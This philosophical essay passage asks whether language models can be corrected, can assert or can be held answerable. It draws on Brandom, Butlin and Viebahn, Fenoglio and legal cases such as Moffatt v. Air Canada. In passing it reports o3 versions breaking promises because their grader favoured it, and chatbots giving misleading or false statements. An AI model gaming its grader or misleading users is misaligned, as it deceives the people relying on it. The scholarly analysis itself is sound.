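Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. On the account that the argument from ratings relied on, this depends on whether training selected those states for carrying information that led to success. A model that takes in pixels might still represent only patterns of pixels.

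The evidence supports the part of the claim about sufficiency, because a model can receive input from the world without using it. Wu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same scenes and speech. It learned which words occurred together but barely learned to use the scenes. The vision models that ignored altered pictures had the right input too.

Showing that perception isn't necessary is harder. In the experiment with transcripts, a model linked words to scenes without any images, but the scenes were also text. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols connect with one another. It doesn't show that a model with only text can connect a word with a physical book. Whether it can depends on the theory of representation, and people on either side of that debate could accept the results of an experiment like this one.

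Even if a text-only model can be mistaken about Alice's milk without perception, it needs a message, a reading or a picture to find out that it is mistaken. Perception may be the most direct way to find out, so whether a model needs perception to be mistaken matters less for correction than it may seem.

A body also lets a system choose what to look at next. In a photograph, the milk may be hidden behind the juice, and the model has only what the photographer chose to show. A robot could move the juice, or lift the milk carton to find out whether it is empty. Whether the language model learns anything from this depends on how it is integrated into the robot.

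Shanahan's example is SayCan, a robot from 2022 that followed instructions such as a request to clear up a spill. Its language model scored possible actions for usefulness, and a separate part of the system used the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action was at that moment. Suppose the language model gives "find a sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a mop" 0.3, while the feasibility scores are 0.1 for the sponge and 0.9 for the mop. If the robot multiplies the scores, the mop wins by 0.27 to 0.06. The surroundings have corrected the robot's choice, but the language model's scores did not depend on them and would still be higher for the sponge. Shanahan stresses that the model had learned its language only from text, and not by doing things with other speakers.

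Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that attaching a language model to a robot in this way gives its words no new connection to things. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language, and the robot's joint positions and movements. If training strengthens whatever helps the robot pick up the carton, a state that represents juice as milk leads to the wrong drink, not just to a sentence that a rater dislikes.

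A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until they behave successfully, and that people judge what counts as success in both cases. The objection has some force, because the controller in Alice's fridge turns on the cooling when the temperature rises, yet we don't usually think it believes anything about the milk. But the controller responds to one quantity in one way, so it has nothing else to revise when a reading is unexpected. A robot that lifts an empty carton could stop pouring, change its answer to Bob and put milk on the shopping list. It would have to do all three without a separate instruction for each to show that it had accepted the correction.

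## Whether a model can answer for what it says

A robot that changes its plans when it lifts an empty carton has accepted a correction in a practical sense. But Bob also expected Alice to answer for what she had told him about the milk, and we can't use sensors to determine whether a model that told him the same thing would owe him anything.

### Commitments and challenges

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's idea of moves in language, argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that to assert something is to take on a commitment. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises his view as saying that people who talk together keep score by tracking what each speaker is committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it, which means having good enough reasons.

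When Alice says that there's milk in the fridge, she commits herself to whatever follows, such as that the fridge isn't empty. She also allows Bob to rely on her claim, so he can promise Priya milk in her tea. In return, she has to defend the claim if he gives her a reason to doubt it, or else give it up. Bob's score might change like this:

| What happens | Is Alice committed to the claim? | Is she entitled to it? |
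|---|---|---|
| She says there's milk | Yes | Yes, unless someone objects |
| Bob says he had cereal an hour ago | Yes | Only if she can answer him |
| Bob finds the shelf bare | Yes | No |
| She says she must have finished it | No | No |

Once Bob has looked, Alice has no right to the claim, but she remains committed to it until she takes it back. Speakers therefore have to withdraw claims themselves.

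If Priya complains to Bob about her black tea, he can say that Alice told him there was milk, and the complaint passes to Alice. It's less clear where the complaint goes if a chatbot told him. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to text that claims more than its grounds support. Readers may use the exaggerated claim as a premise in their own reasoning, and nobody holds its source accountable for their conclusions.

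### Two requirements for assertion

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can assert something only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to describe how things are. The people or other agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

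Butlin and Viebahn hold that base models lack the descriptive function. A base model is trained to produce likely text, whether or not it is true, so when it continues a novel with a character's lie, it is doing what it was trained to do. Models trained further for correctness may have acquired a descriptive function, for much the same reason Coelho Mollo and Millière gave. But Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction even these models.

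Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what a sanction involves on this view:

1. The people a speaker talks to keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to these assessments because raters' judgements of their credibility shaped them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to its own record, but people don't seem to be sanctioning it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. They don't define what it takes to have interests, but suggest that a system would probably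 have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

### Is a low reward a sanction?

A thumbs-down resembles a sanction because it can make a model less likely to repeat an answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses "sanction" in this looser sense when it describes people sanctioning machines, but the same sense also covers pressing the thermometer's button.

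A low reward is still unlike the credibility Alice loses with Bob. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that reward models track the combined preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the current user. If Bob stops believing a chatbot halfway through a conversation, no reward falls. When a reward falls during training, a program adjusts some of the model's weights, and the calculation is the same whether or not anything in the model wanted a higher reward.

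The late versions of o3 are a harder case, because they broke a promise far more often when they had learned that their grader favoured breaking it. If caring about something only takes a stable tendency to bring it about, those versions may have cared about their scores. But caring about a high score is different from caring about being believed. A model that pursues its grader's approval will tell Bob a falsehood whenever the grader prefers one, and losing his trust doesn't hinder that pursuit. Bob's disbelief therefore wouldn't be a sanction, even if the model cared about its scores in this sense.

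Lasting memory would strengthen a chatbot's case on the other two conditions, but it wouldn't give the chatbot anything to lose. Suppose software saves a note each time a user catches a mistake, and the chatbot reads before answering that it was wrong about African borders in 6 of its last 20 conversations. It now hedges about Burundi, and users, who can see the same record, check what it tells them. The chatbot has a reputation and responds to it. A thermometer could also display its past errors and report a wider range of temperatures to allow for them, and it has nothing to lose either. The company that sells the chatbot has something to lose, since users who no longer trust the chatbot may cancel their subscriptions.

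The conclusion might change for a system that needed people's trust to carry out a long project. If an AI agent ran a small shop for months and suppliers refused to deal with it after it misled them, its loss of credibility would interfere with its work. It would still be unclear whether this was bad for the agent or only for the shop's owner.

### Speakers by degrees

Requiring that losing credibility be bad for the speaker also rules out some speakers whom people correct. Williams and Bayne see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for a small child, yet a carer can say "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" and the child can learn from it. In another of their examples, a toddler answers a question about her day with "zoo!". She seems to be telling her parents where she went, although she may understand little about what they believe or what she owes them.

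Williams and Bayne conclude that the ability to assert develops gradually, and call toddlers and current chatbots "proto-asserters", though they don't claim that the two are alike in other ways. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can defend and explain its statements, and it can switch from stating facts to telling a story. Some philosophers object that assertion, like promising, doesn't come in degrees. This is plausible for promises between adults, but if it were true of assertion, each child would make a first full assertion on some particular day, which is harder to believe.

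Still, a model can have some of the abilities that go together in older children and lack others. The small model OLMo-2, for example, often conceded an objection but kept its answer. If Alice said "you're right" and then repeated that there was milk, Bob wouldn't think she had withdrawn anything. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots couldn't apologise even if they could assert, because producing other people's first-person language doesn't give a system beliefs about itself. On that view, Gemini 3 took no blame when it apologised to Karpathy for "gaslighting" him.

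### Learning the norms and being bound by them

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, is more optimistic about what models get from text. He follows Brandom in holding that words get their meaning from the norms that govern their use in a community, so each word doesn't need a separate link to a thing. People who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can infer the norms from the patterns. He extends Bender and Koller's story with two more islanders who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks. If the octopus had listened to them too, it could have given good advice about the bear.

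There is some evidence that models have learned norms of assertion in particular. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined which of four sentences models would allow a speaker called Robin to say in each of 12 situations, and compared their judgements with several possible rules, such as that she may say anything true, or may assert only what her evidence justifies. The models probably followed a rule that Robin may say only what she believes, except when she isn't asserting anything, such as when she reads aloud or teases someone.

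Gubelmann's argument supports the claim that models can learn the norms of a practice, which is weaker than the claim that they take part in it. A person can know the rules of chess without being in a game. In another paper from 2024, he argued that language models cannot yet perform speech acts.

Fenoglio argues that no increase in ability would make a model a participant in conversation. Only people judge whether its output is correct, and only people bear the consequences. The output is a possible move that counts for nothing until somebody takes it up. If the model produces "Uganda lies south of Rwanda", a person can judge the sentence wrong, but on this view the model hasn't made a mistake, because it never took on a commitment. Fenoglio accepts that no evidence about behaviour could show otherwise, since a commitment depends on a speaker's position among other people.

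Ability alone often doesn't give people standing either. A teenager may gain the right to sign a contract overnight without becoming any wiser. But people can change the laws and customs that set that age. Fenoglio leaves open whether "future institutional arrangements" could give an artificial system the standing it lacks. If they could, the claim that people alone supply the norms would describe how people treat models now, not a permanent limit on what models can be.

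Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models can't assert because they don't show their listeners the respect that cooperative speakers do. Cooperative speakers respect the people they talk to by properly taking those people's goals in the conversation into account and acting accordingly. Anyone who benefits from this respect owes the same in return, and is "mooching" if they don't give it. Almotahari holds that people don't owe models this respect, and infers that models can't have been showing it. This rules out assertion, on Almotahari's account, because assertion at its best passes on knowledge through this kind of cooperation. The argument will persuade only readers who already agree that people don't owe models this respect. Someone who thought that a model did take a user's goals into account could conclude instead that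 the user owes the model some respect.

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that much of this disagreement comes from the theory of meaning each side starts with. A theory that requires a speaker to intend to produce a belief in the listener excludes models, while one that looks at how people use, challenge and repair what is said can include them. Leighton therefore asks in what sense models participate, and for what purposes, and concludes that they respond to norms, because they adjust when challenged, but don't own them, because they don't treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to.

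Leighton also describes how a claim can be answerable to the facts even when the thing that carries it isn't answerable to anybody. When Pittsburgh builds a new street, people have to revise the map, and the map is about Pittsburgh partly because they treat a missing street as a reason to revise it. Similarly, Bob can reject a chatbot's sentence about Uganda because of where Uganda is, without first deciding what kind of speaker the chatbot is. But someone who has lost money by relying on a chatbot needs to know who will answer for what it said, whichever theory of meaning they prefer.

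### Who pays for a false statement

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied, but the airline refused to pay. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update the chatbot.

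In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the argument, saying it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since the airline didn't explain how it worked.

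The Air Canada ruling fits the idea that a chatbot can speak as someone's proxy. In an example that Williams and Bayne take from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. He is responsible for the request even though she makes it. Air Canada likewise used its chatbot to speak to customers. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role, because no person or company has endorsed the particular things it says.

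In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for the company. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, given the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and what he already knew. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. Fenoglio holds that the consequences of acting on an output fall on the people who endorsed and deployed it. In this case the journalist didn't act on the output, and nobody had to answer for the false statement.

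Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. This account may fit the journalist, who didn't believe what he read, better than Moffatt, who relied on a chatbot's answer when buying tickets. Williams and Bayne object that the account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

Another approach is to make the claim easier to challenge. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, considers a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary is seriously corrupt. Jülich argues that the chatbot shouldn't give a flat yes or no without a certificate showing what entitles it to the answer. Auditors could check the certificate, and the public could contest it. In Brandom's terms, this would let people examine the entitlement without first finding a speaker who will defend the claim, but it wouldn't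 give them anyone to blame if the certificate was worthless.

### Three meanings of "corrected"

Some of these disputes persist because people use "corrected" to mean different things. It can mean only that the output changed. In this sense, Meng and colleagues corrected GPT-2 XL when they edited it to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. This sense doesn't require any of the five conditions to hold in full, because any new answer counts and the change needn't spread or last.

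It can also mean that the output changed because the claim was false. One sign of this is that a change is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true:

dependence on truth = P(output changes | claim is false) / P(output changes | claim is true)

A value of 1 means that the truth made no difference. When users challenged GPT-4 without giving a reason, it changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, which gives a value of about 3. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the changes, because GPT-4 may have been less sure of its wrong answers. A stronger case needs some way for the fact itself to affect the change, such as a rater who looks at a map or a shelf that weighs the milk.

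This meaning requires all the conditions except answerability, so a cook can correct a thermometer in this sense.

A speaker is corrected in the strictest sense when they were answerable for a false claim and withdrew it because it was false. All five conditions apply to this sense. If Alice withdrew a true claim just to end an argument, she would not have been corrected.

| What "corrected" means | Conditions required | Who has it in mind |
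|---|---|---|
| The output changed | None in full | Meng and colleagues, when they count successful edits |
| It changed because the claim was false | Standard, access, diagnosis, uptake | Coelho Mollo and Millière; Shanahan, who denies that a bare model can update beliefs this way; Leighton, on responding to norms |
| An answerable speaker withdrew it | All five | Brandom; Butlin and Viebahn; Fenoglio |

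The papers in the table rarely define correction directly, so these are the meanings their arguments depend on. Williams and Bayne fall between the last two meanings, because they count a chatbot's responsiveness to correction as a partial form of answerability. Leighton's claim that models adjust when people correct them doesn't contradict Fenoglio's claim that no model ever makes a mistake of its own.

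In Moffatt's case, different parties did what Alice did by herself in the kitchen. The chatbot made the claim, an employee recognised that it was misleading and promised to change the chatbot, and the airline paid compensation only after a tribunal ordered it to.
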